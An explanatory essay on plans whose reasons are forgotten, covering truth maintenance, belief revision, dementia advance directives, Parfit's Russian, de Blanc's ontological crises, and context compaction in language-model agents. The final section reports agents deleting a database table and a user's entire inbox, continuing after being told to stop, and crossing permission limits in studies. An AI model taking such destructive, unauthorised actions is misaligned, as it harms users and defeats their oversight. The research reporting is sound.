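| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | it goes on trying to sell |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | it goes on trying to sell, since it still can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it stops if it has dropped the goal of selling |

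Under open-minded commitment, the owner will drop the intention if she drops the goal of selling. But to see when that goal is outdated, she needs to know that it depended on the road. If she has forgotten this, she will keep the goal and act just as she would under single-minded commitment.

### Following a withdrawn assumption through a plan

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the justifications for its conclusions. The program labels each statement "in" if it currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. A justification lists the statements that must be in, and sometimes others that must be out, for a conclusion to be in.

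Suppose the program manages the owner's plan and stores these entries:

- **The road will be built:** in as long as "the council has cancelled the road" is out.
- **Step 1, sell in September:** in if "the road will be built" and "rents nearby are affordable" are both in.
- **Step 2, take the landlord's flat:** in if step 1 is in.
- **Step 3, borrow the van:** in if steps 1 and 2 are both in.

At first the program has no reason to believe that the council has cancelled the road, so it labels the assumption that the road will be built "in". The belief that rents are affordable is also in. Step 1 needs both statements, so it is in, and steps 2 and 3 follow from it. In August the program learns of the cancellation and labels it in, so the assumption about the road goes "out". Step 1 goes out because it has lost one of the statements it needs, and steps 2 and 3 go out because they depend on step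 1. The belief about rents stays in because its support has not changed.

If the owner also wants the flat because it is near her mother's hospital, this second justification keeps step 2 in after step 1 goes out. Step 3 still goes out because it depends on both steps. The program therefore identifies which parts of the plan to question, but it doesn't determine what the owner should do next. She may still decide to sell for a reason that wasn't in the original plan.

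The program also does not let statements support each other in a circle. Suppose step 1 had a second justification, "she is taking the landlord's flat", while her only reason for taking the flat was that she was selling. Once the road was no longer a reason, neither statement could keep the other in. People easily fall into such circles, because each half of an established plan makes the other half look necessary. A deposit she has already paid is different, because it remains a fact whatever she decides about the sale.

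In the theory of belief revision that Peter Gärdenfors developed with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, an agent keeps no record of which beliefs it derived from which. It has a set of beliefs and, in one version, an ordering of how firmly it holds them. When it learns something that conflicts with the set, it gives up enough beliefs to restore consistency and otherwise changes as little as it can. This resembles Harman's view that people don't keep track of the grounds for their beliefs.

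Learning that the road is cancelled contradicts the belief that the road will be built, but not the belief that selling is better than staying, so an agent that looked only for contradictions would keep the second belief. The ordering can prevent this. Let a be "the road will be built" and s be "selling is better". On the account that Gärdenfors and Makinson gave in 1988, an agent that gives up a keeps s only if it held "a or s" more firmly than a. An agent with separate grounds for s meets this condition, since "a or s" would still be true if the road were cancelled, but an agent whose only ground for s was the road gives up both beliefs.

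An agent can therefore respond correctly without a list of reasons if the ordering is right. But the ordering then contains the information that s depends on a, which the list would have recorded. The owner who has forgotten about the road can't work out this dependence from how firmly she believes in selling.

### Watching what the choice depended on

In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (1998), Manuela Veloso, Martha Pollack and Michael Cox used stored reasons to decide what a planner should monitor. A planner in a changing world needs current information, but if it checks everything it has no time left to plan. The three researchers had a planning program called Prodigy set up monitors while it planned, each tracking a feature of the world that had figured in the program's reasons for a choice.

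Some of these features concern options that the planner rejected. Suppose that in March the owner decided to sell her house rather than let it, because the council required a £6,000 licence for letting. In July the council abolishes the licence. She can still find a buyer, a flat and a van, so a check on the steps of her plan would show no problem. But she would not have chosen to sell if the licence had been free, and a monitor on the licence would detect that this reason for selling had gone.

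A monitor also works without the argument that produced it. In March the owner could have asked a friend to ring her if the council changed the licence fee. In September she might have no idea why the call mattered, but it would still make her look again at letting. Monitors cover only what the planner thought of at the time, though. If the owner took it for granted in March that she would keep her job, she won't have set a monitor on that.

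### Bold and cautious agents

Without such monitors, a planner can still reconsider at regular intervals. Researchers have compared policies of this kind in Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes for points. New holes appear as it works, so it must repeatedly choose between finishing its current job and starting a new one. Cariani describes an agent Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested there, which reconsidered only when another hole was worth more than the current one by a fixed number of points.

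The agent could then deliberate with a finer measure, which divided a hole's score by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the total distance from the hole to the tiles needed to fill it. Suppose the agent is heading for a 40-point hole that is 2 squares away and needs one tile from 3 squares away. This hole rates 40/(2 + 6), or 5. A 60-point hole then appears 10 squares away, with its tile 5 squares from it, and rates 60/(10 + 10), or 3. If a difference of 10 points triggers reconsideration, the agent stops to compare the ratings and then carries on to the first hole. Because the trigger compares only scores and ignores distances, the agent has spent a little time on deliberation that didn't change its plan.

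David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a bold one only after finishing its current job, and a third after a fixed number of ticks between those extremes. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening their decisions, while cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents stubborn, since changing a plan can take more boldness than keeping it.

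A calculation shows how the rate of change can reverse the ranking. The numbers are invented and do not come from Kinny and Georgeff's experiment. An agent must walk 10 steps to reach a hole, and each step takes one unit of time. The hole has a fixed chance of disappearing during each step. Choosing a target takes half a unit. The bold agent chooses once and walks all 10 steps. The cautious agent chooses a target before every step, so it abandons a vanished hole at once. A third agent chooses once, remembers that its choice depends on the hole being there, and spends a twentieth of a unit after each step checking that it still is.

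| Chance per step that the hole disappears | Bold | Cautious | Glances at the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The table gives the average number of holes each agent fills in 100 units of time. The bold agent beats the cautious one until the chance of disappearance reaches about 8 per cent per step. The third agent does about as well as the bold one in the slow world and better than both in the faster ones, because it can identify what to check and do so with little effort.

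The comparison favors the third agent because its choice depends on a single visible fact. If the choice depended on twenty facts that each took a twentieth of a unit to check, checking them all would take a whole unit, twice as long as choosing a target from scratch. The agent would then do better to forget its reasons and deliberate again.

The choice between boldness and caution matters more for a forgetful agent. It can't tell which changes in the world affect its plans, so it has to set its rate of review by how fast the world changes in general. An agent that reviews on a fixed schedule treats every plan as equally suspect, much as Hirshleifer and Welch's forgetful agents give every past decision the same weight.

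### What is worth writing down

In March the owner could have written "Selling because of the road" on a card in ten minutes. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the council would cancel the road by September, and a 70 per cent chance that without the card she would not connect the cancellation to the sale. The card would then save her an expected £2,800 (0.1 × 0.7 × £40,000). It is clearly worth writing for a plan that takes six months to carry out and is this expensive to get wrong. The case for recording reasons is weaker for a program that makes thousands of small choices an hour and finishes most of them within a second, because storing and updating its reasons could take longer than planning again when something goes wrong.

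How much she should write depends on what might happen. "Reopen if the road is cancelled" covers cancellation but is little help if the council delays the road by five years or moves it 300 metres further away. To judge those changes, she needs to know that she expected noise to take £50,000 off the price, so that she can estimate what a smaller or later loss would mean for her plan.

A list of reasons can mislead the owner if it doesn't show whether she needed all of them. Suppose the card reads "the road; rents are low". If she needed both reasons to justify selling, the road's cancellation should reopen the plan, but if either was enough alone, she can carry on. Doyle's program records the difference by storing either one justification with two requirements or two justifications with one requirement each. People's notes to themselves rarely record it, though the owner could do so by adding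 "both needed".

Recording the reasons for a resolution can sometimes make it easier to break. Suppose the smoker writes on a card that she is stopping because of her cough. Three weeks later the cough clears up, and she can use the card as an excuse to smoke just when she most wants one. On Holton's account, an intention should be open to reconsideration when its purpose has gone, so she could tell herself she was only following the rule. She would be safer with a card that also recorded what she expected to feel: "In three weeks I will feel better and think I can smoke again."

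## Plans that outlast a change in the agent's abilities or concepts

A card that records the owner's reasons helps her in September only if she can still follow them and the card's words still mean to her what they meant in March. Over a few years, neither is certain. By the time an agent carries out a plan, she may reason worse or better than when she made it, or she may describe the world in different terms.

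Illness may leave an owner unable to follow the calculations she made in March, even though she still intends to sell. If the relevant facts haven't changed, she has more reason to trust those calculations than any she makes now. But some illnesses also change what a person enjoys and cares about, and then it is less clear that her earlier self was the better judge.

### Advance directives in dementia

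In an advance directive, someone who can still make medical decisions leaves written instructions for a time when she can't. Much of the debate about these directives concerns Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change* that Margo listened to the same songs again and again and did not remember her carers' names, but the doctor who described her thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, years earlier, Margo had said she would not want her life prolonged if she developed dementia. Suppose she put this in writing and now has an infection that antibiotics would cure.

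Margo no longer intends to refuse treatment, because she has forgotten her decision and the values behind it, and her doctors would have to carry it out for her. The dispute is about whether her decision should still count.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why we should ever respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects this because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. On the "integrity" view he prefers, autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives by their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so respect for autonomy requires following the choices she made while she still had it, including choices about how her life should end, but doesn't require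 following her present ones. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin supports this view with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks he should have the transfusion, because he has made a new autonomous choice. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled to have been given blood when he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it.

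Dworkin concludes that the deranged man's plea doesn't count because the man lacks the capacity to revoke his earlier decision. The expected regret doesn't explain this verdict, since Dworkin would also give blood to a sane man who begs for it today and will be appalled tomorrow.

A critic could answer that the deranged man still has his faith, just as someone building a wardrobe is still committed to building it when she stops for lunch. Margo's old values will not return, so the case for following them is weaker than the comparison with him suggests.

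Dworkin accepts that his argument has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she refused in advance, respect for her autonomy requires her doctors to withhold it. He allows that they may have other good reasons to treat her, but holds that treating her would violate her autonomy. His argument applies only when a patient actually made a decision with such circumstances in mind. Relatives cannot invoke precedent autonomy by arguing that refusing treatment would have been in character.

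In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also argued that following the directive could be better for Margo herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, and critical interests, which concern whether what a person values comes about. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and we can still preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks we can serve Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as an undignified end in the same way, even though she no longer understands that interest.

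The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives more weight to the patient's present interests. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury will harm their well-being, because they don't foresee how far they will adapt. Someone who writes a directive may therefore be refusing a life she would enjoy. Dresser adds that patients have often forgotten the values and desires that led them to write their directives. She wants families and doctors to consider how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would be painful or distressing. In an earlier article, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser held that directives to hasten death should sometimes be set aside when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

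The point about poor predictions counts strongly against a directive that someone wrote because she expected to be miserable. It counts less against the lawyer Norman Cantor, whose views Byers (2020) discusses in *Eudaimonia and well-being*. Cantor thinks that living with dementia, even contentedly, would conflict with his idea of dignity, and he cares how people will remember him after his death. His decision doesn't depend on expecting to be unhappy, so if he turned out to be happy, his doctors would need some reason other than a mistaken prediction to treat him. Byers reports one from Jennifer Hawkins, who argues that nothing can be good for a person at a given time unless it improves her experience then or she values it then.

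How well a directive fits a patient's situation depends partly on the reasons behind it. If Margo refused treatment because she feared years of distress, that reason no longer applies now that she is content. If she refused it because she shared Cantor's idea of dignity, the reason still applies, although Dresser would deny that it justifies letting her die. If the directive contains only the instruction, her doctors may be unable to tell which reason she had, because Margo can no longer explain it.

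### Patients who can value but cannot plan

Dworkin assumes that Margo now has only experiential interests. Jaworska disputes this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). The capacity for autonomy, as Dworkin understands it, includes the ability to hold values and the ability to act on them, and dementia can destroy the second well before the first. Sergeant describes one of Jaworska's examples, a patient who could not name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom but wanted to volunteer for research because she thought she should "help her fellow man".

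Jaworska concludes that a patient's present values should govern her care for as long as she can value things, and that other people should help her act on them. Similarly, a homeowner who hires an agent because she cannot negotiate keeps her authority over the sale. But a patient with dementia, unlike the homeowner, may be unable to tell the people acting for her when they have misunderstood her.

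Karin Jongsma objects that patients don't choose which values to lose. In her view, an athlete who can no longer run may decide to care about something else, but a patient whose disease has erased a value has not decided to give it up. Jongsma concludes that the patient's remaining values should not take priority over those in the directive. Sergeant replies that people acquire many of their values from parents, teachers and chance meetings without choosing them, and that we respect those values because people affirm them.

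Sergeant illustrates the reply with Carl, a teacher who, as a teenager, cared for his grandmother until she no longer knew him. Carl tells his doctor he wants no life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family. A car crash then destroys his memories of his grandmother's dementia. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he no longer thinks recognising his family should matter to the decision. Sergeant thinks Carl's doctor should obviously respect his new preference, although Carl didn't choose to forget. In a second version, Carl loses the same memories through Alzheimer's disease and says he has learned to enjoy the experiences he has left. Sergeant thinks Carl's present values should again prevail.

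After the crash, Carl can listen to an account of his grandmother's last years, ask himself whether it changes his mind, and revoke his instructions. With advanced Alzheimer's, he may be unable to do this, so the crash case shows only that a competent change of mind is valid even if the person has forgotten their reasons. Sergeant replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a patient who has lost some of it can still have a claim to guide her own care.

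Carl's dementia has changed his evidence as well as his values. Caring for his grandmother taught the younger Carl what her illness was like for the people around her, and the patient has lost that knowledge. However, the patient has learned how it feels to live with dementia, which the younger Carl could only guess. It would be reasonable to trust the younger Carl about the effect on his family, and the patient about whether his days are worth living to him. But this does not settle how much each view should count in the decision.

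Dworkin's argument also depends on the person with dementia being the same person who wrote the directive, and he admits that he would have to abandon much of it otherwise. Some philosophers think that a person survives only as long as enough of her memories and character do. On this view, Margo's directive may have come from somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock respond by suggesting that if the patient is no longer a person, the one who wrote the directive has something like a property right over her, as people have over their own corpses. This is difficult to accept when the patient can still feel pain and pleasure.

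The standard legal approach favours the earlier self. Those deciding for a patient who used to be competent should follow her directive if she wrote one. If she didn't, they should work out what she would have chosen, given her past decisions and values. They should rely on a more general view of her interests only if they know too little to do that.

According to Sergeant, clinicians have historically paid more attention to how patients with dementia are faring at the time. The Royal Dutch Medical Association used to hold that patients had to confirm a euthanasia directive before a doctor could act on it, but the Dutch guidelines no longer require this. The Dutch Supreme Court has also acquitted a doctor who sedated a partly resisting patient with Alzheimer's disease to carry out the euthanasia she had requested in her directive. Unlike Margo, that patient was widely believed to be suffering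 severely.

American law on assisted dying is stricter. In *Advance directives for refusing life-sustaining treatment in dementia*, Steinbock and Menzel explain that patients must be competent when they take the lethal drug, so an advance request for it is invalid.

### When the agent has become a better reasoner

A chess player finds a notebook that she kept when she was fifteen. On one page, she planned to play a particular move against a rival if a certain position arose. On another, she wrote, "Never lend money to Tom." She is now thirty, a much stronger player and a better judge of character, and she can see no point in either.

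She should give up the chess move more readily than the rule about Tom. Everything relevant to the move is on the board, so if the move had a point, she would probably find it. The rule may have come from something Tom did that she has since forgotten, and better judgement will not help her remember it.

Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the owner's failed reconstruction, can also be used to calculate this difference. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 such plans are right, and that at fifteen the player was no better than the owner at finding the case for one, so that failure would have lowered her confidence from 80 to 70 per cent. At thirty, she finds a good case for 95 per cent of the right plans and mistakenly thinks she has found one for only 10 per cent of the wrong ones. She therefore fails to find a case for 40 right plans and 180 wrong ones, so failure lowers her confidence to 40/220,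 or about 18 per cent.

Most of the evidence for the rule about Tom is gone, so suppose she would find a good case for it only 20 per cent of the time if it is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Out of 800 right rules and 200 wrong ones, she would then fail to find a good case for 640 of the right ones and 180 of the wrong ones, so she should still be 78 per cent confident in the rule. This result follows from Bayes' rule and invented numbers, not from a study of people whose abilities have improved.

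The calculation assumes that she has become better at telling good reasons from bad ones. If she has mainly become more inventive, and can find a persuasive case for wrong plans almost as often as for right ones, then failing to find one is much weaker evidence against a plan.

As she improves, she may also think less of her earlier judgement. If she decides that only half of her teenage chess plans were sound, and she can't find the point of one, she should be about 5 per cent confident in it. She has less reason to lower her initial confidence in the rule about Tom, since a fifteen-year-old can remember well enough that somebody failed to pay her back.

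Becoming a better reasoner doesn't by itself end an intention. If the player is still settled on the move, she still has the intention she formed at fifteen, but she has a good reason to reconsider it. Ferrero would say the plan has lost its authority, because he thinks it keeps that authority only if her conditions for deliberating have not improved overall. Before she drops the rule about Tom, she can ask what could have made it sensible and whether her younger self was likely to have known it. If Tom had borrowed from half her class, she probably did know something, and she should keep the rule until she has asked an old classmate.

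### A Russian who loses his ideals

People's values can also change while their reasoning stays just as good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

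Parfit's nobleman is in almost the reverse position of the forgetful owner. He may remember every argument for giving up the land, but they no longer move him and he no longer intends to do it. He has not lost any evidence that he could defer to. Discovering that the peasants would be cheated out of the land within a year would be a defeater that his younger self could have accepted. But he has only stopped caring about what he used to care about, so asking whether his younger or older self reasons better will not help his wife.

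Parfit distinguishes the wife's situation from that of someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes. When the friend begs for one, addiction is clouding his judgement, so his begging need not cancel the promise. Most people think that someone whose judgement is not clouded can always release another person from a promise made to him. A general can order his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. By this standard, the husband can release his wife.

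She can deny this if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit holds that a person's survival consists in connections such as memory and character, which can weaken over time. He thinks the wife could therefore reasonably see the young man as an earlier self who no longer exists, and whom she would betray by agreeing. Only the young man could have released her, just as only a dead friend could have released someone from a promise to look after his children.

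In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that Parfit also thinks a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife's promise may still stand, but it has become a promise to help one man give away another's land. Beck adds that she will also have changed over those twenty years or so, and may no longer be the self who promised. The husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, which may give him some right to release her from the promise.

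These objections make it hard to defend the plan by appealing to a change of self. If the two men are different people, the younger one may not have authority over the land. If they are the same person, it is hard to see why the husband's later decision should not prevail, as the general's does.

### Goals defined in a model that the agent replaces

An agent may also keep its abilities and values but stop using the concepts in which it stated its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an artificial agent that uses a model of the world, or ontology, to predict the results of its actions. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis,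 which the agent has to resolve before it can plan towards its goal.

In one example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so its definition of temperature may no longer apply. The designer could have avoided this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. However, the agent might then learn to change the readings without changing the temperature, which is what the designer wanted to control.

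De Blanc's procedure translates the goal by matching the states of the two models. It looks for a mapping, φ, from each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each. It also looks for a mapping in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. Good mappings let each model stand in for the other in two ways:

- **Predicting the results of actions.** Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction.
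- **Predicting observations.** Translate a state from the new model into the old one, and use the old model to predict what the sensors will show. This should match what the new model predicts.

The same tests run in the opposite direction. Let T₀ and T₁ stand for the old and new models' predictions about a given action, and A₀ and A₁ for their predictions about the sensors. The procedure chooses the mappings that make this total as small as possible, adding up the terms with T over all actions:

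D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search found several possible pairs of mappings, and the best from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent then gives each new square the average utility of the old squares it maps to.

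| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was square 4 | Utility if the goal was square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore goes to square 5, the new right end, as most people would expect. The last column follows from de Blanc's mapping but is not in his paper.

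The mapping between the models cannot be perfect because their corridors have different lengths. In the new model, an agent that moves right from square 3 is certain to reach square 4. Predicting the same move through the old model gives probabilities of about 36 per cent for square 4 and about 50 per cent for square 5. But the old model correctly predicts that an agent in square 5 will stay there if it tries to move right, so the mapping is most reliable where it matters for this goal.

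De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements, and takes too much computation for large models.

### When a translation needs the plan's purpose

De Blanc also mentions an answer he finds less plausible, that perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. This would be right if the designer had wanted the agent three steps from a machine at the left end. If the designer had wanted it beside a door at the right end, it should go to square 5. Both purposes led to square 4 in the old model, so the utility function doesn't show which one the designer had. The procedure compares only the two models' predictions, so it can't recover a purpose that nobody recorded.

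The same problem can arise with a plan stated in words, though this is an inference from de Blanc's example rather than something he argues. Suppose the owner's solicitor discovers in August that what the owner has always called "the house" is two separate properties, a building and a large garden behind it. Her plan to sell the house could now translate into selling the building, the garden or both.

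If one buyer wants both the building and the garden at a good price, the owner doesn't need to choose between them. Selling both carries out her plan on any reading, and it is natural to say that she has kept the same intention. But suppose one buyer wants only the building and another wants only the garden. "The house" fits the building better, so a translation based on resemblance would favour selling the building. That is the right choice if she wanted to escape the stairs, but if she wanted £60,000 to pay off a debt, she might do better to sell the garden and stay where she is. If she has forgotten her purpose, she can't settle this by thinking harder about what she meant by "the house", because in March she had no reason to distinguish the building from the garden.

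A plan's main term may also turn out to refer to nothing. Some nineteenth-century astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet supposed to orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury and explain an irregularity in Mercury's motion. Suppose one of them plans to photograph Vulcan at the next eclipse, then learns that it doesn't exist. She cannot translate this plan, and her intention should end, as with any plan she learns is impossible. If she remembers that she wanted to explain Mercury's motion, which Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually did, she can form a new plan for that purpose. If she remembers only that she wanted a picture of Vulcan, she has nothing left to pursue.

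De Blanc's procedure would not detect this by itself. It has to match every state of the new model with something in the old one, so it always produces a translation, even when the fit is terrible. An agent using it would need a further rule to reject any translation whose total mismatch is too large.

The problem is harder to notice when the empty term occurs in the reasons for a plan and not in the plan itself. Suppose a physician plans to bleed a patient on Tuesday to cure her fever by restoring the balance of her humours, the four fluids that doctors once thought determined health. On Monday he becomes convinced that there is no such balance. His plan still makes sense in his new terms, because the patient has blood and he has a lancet. If he remembers why he meant to bleed her, he will look for another cure. But if he has forgotten, nothing in the plan will seem out of date, and he will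 bleed her as planned.

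## Language-model agents whose reasoning is discarded while the plan is kept

Unlike the physician, who forgot his reason by accident, a language-model agent can lose its reasons halfway through a task because the software around it deletes them to save space. Such an agent consists of a language model, which writes text in response to text, and a program that carries out the commands the model writes and reports the results. The model normally keeps no memory of its own between steps, so before each step the program sends it the task and a record of what has happened so far.

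The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. The program may then cut the oldest text, which can include the user's instructions. Or it may have a model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes, the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

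An agent can also lose its reasoning long before its context window is full. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and resending it at every step is expensive, so some systems delete the reasoning from earlier turns and keep only the actions and their results. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares how four providers handle earlier reasoning. OpenAI recommends carrying it forward, Google warns that results may suffer without it, Anthropic's servers strip it from old turns, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard it.

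### A step that loses its condition

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its order records to a new database table. On Monday the agent works out that it can delete the old table once the accounts department's weekly report reads from the new one. A colleague named Priya will make that change on Thursday. The agent writes a plan:

1. Copy the orders to the new table.
2. Check that the totals match.
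3. Delete the old table after Priya switches the report.

By Tuesday the agent has finished the first two steps and its context window is full. The program prompts the model for a summary, and the model writes: "Orders copied. Totals match. Decision: retire the old table. Next step: delete it." The program discards the rest of the context. The agent rechecks the totals, which still match, and deletes the old table, and on Wednesday the report fails.

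The summary was accurate but left out the condition, and nothing in the database shows that a report depends on the table. Including the words "after Priya switches the report" would have prevented the mistake.

But those words would not have restored the rationale. Suppose the summary keeps the condition but not the reason for it, and the company abolishes the report on Tuesday. An agent that knew the reason could delete the table at once, but one that knew only the condition would wait for a change that Priya will never make. The owner's note about a cancelled road was similarly little help when the road was only delayed.

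Summaries often take this form because the prompts used to request them specify it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 such prompts from agent systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which calls for progress, key decisions, constraints and remaining steps, but not specifically for the reasons behind the decisions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* adds that the agent cannot afterwards tell a plan the summariser wrote from a fact the environment established. In the example, nothing marks "retire the old table" as a conclusion that depended on something else.

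Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described a real case in February 2026. She had told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted by Simon Willison). This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction when that happened. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The lost instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the agent carried on after she messaged it several times to stop.

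### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries lose a user's rules. In one test, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules, stated once in the instructions, against copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules from each summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Each summary draws on the one before, so the losses accumulate, from an average of about one missing rule in the first summary to about two in the tenth. But agents that broke the rules had started before the first summary, so the missing rules don't explain why they started.

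Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. Of these, 81 per cent survived the next summary. The summaries lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but rarely what it was supposed to leave alone.

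*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found heavier losses. No summariser it tested kept more than 28.6 per cent of the side constraints in a set of coding sessions. This is partly because it counted only side constraints, which summaries often lose, while Salle and colleagues also counted requirements for the product itself. But the summaries in their study kept about 64 per cent even of the instructions about how to work, so the choice of models and sessions probably matters too.

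*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents either the full history of a task, a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do, or a summary that omitted those limits. The agents never crossed the limits in the first two conditions, but crossed them in 87 per cent of runs in the third. Shortening the history therefore did not lead agents to cross the limits here, as long as the summary included them.

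A summary can also keep an agent's rules but lose its rationale, or the reverse. Salle and colleagues came closer to testing the loss of rationale in one comparison, where they deleted the agents' written reasoning before the model wrote its summary, so the summary could draw only on the conversation and the commands. On a test in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. Each average comes from at most six runs, so these results are rough.

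Saving the full history in a file that the agent could open did not clearly improve on an ordinary summary for any model. A complete record helps only if something prompts the agent to consult it, and an agent that reads "next step: delete it" has no sign that anything is missing.

### Agents with and without their earlier reasoning

Li and colleagues gave eight open models tasks that involved operating simulated software over two to eight turns. In one condition, the models could read all their earlier reasoning. In another, the researchers deleted the reasoning from every previous turn but kept the actions and results. They ran each condition three times.

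| Model | Success with earlier reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Most of the models did nearly as well without their earlier reasoning, but two failed almost completely. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the worst affected and the least affected of the Qwen models. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning keeps some models on track rather than storing facts for them. The experiment also can't rule out that Baichuan failed because its training never included histories with the reasoning missing.

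Success rates can be similar even when behaviour differs. On one task, Qwen3-8B carried out its plan in 6 commands when it could read its reasoning. Without the reasoning, it arrived at the same plan again but took 410 commands.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3 to 5 per cent on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark, but Li and colleagues found no clear difference. Such small effects seem to depend on the details of the set-up. In conversations, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered average results on three of four measures.

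An agent that relies on old conclusions can make mistakes when its environment has changed. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which agents had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, agents were told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. They could always work this out from their history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the figure was about 2 per cent, and keeping its earlier reasoning as well made no clear difference. In tasks twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

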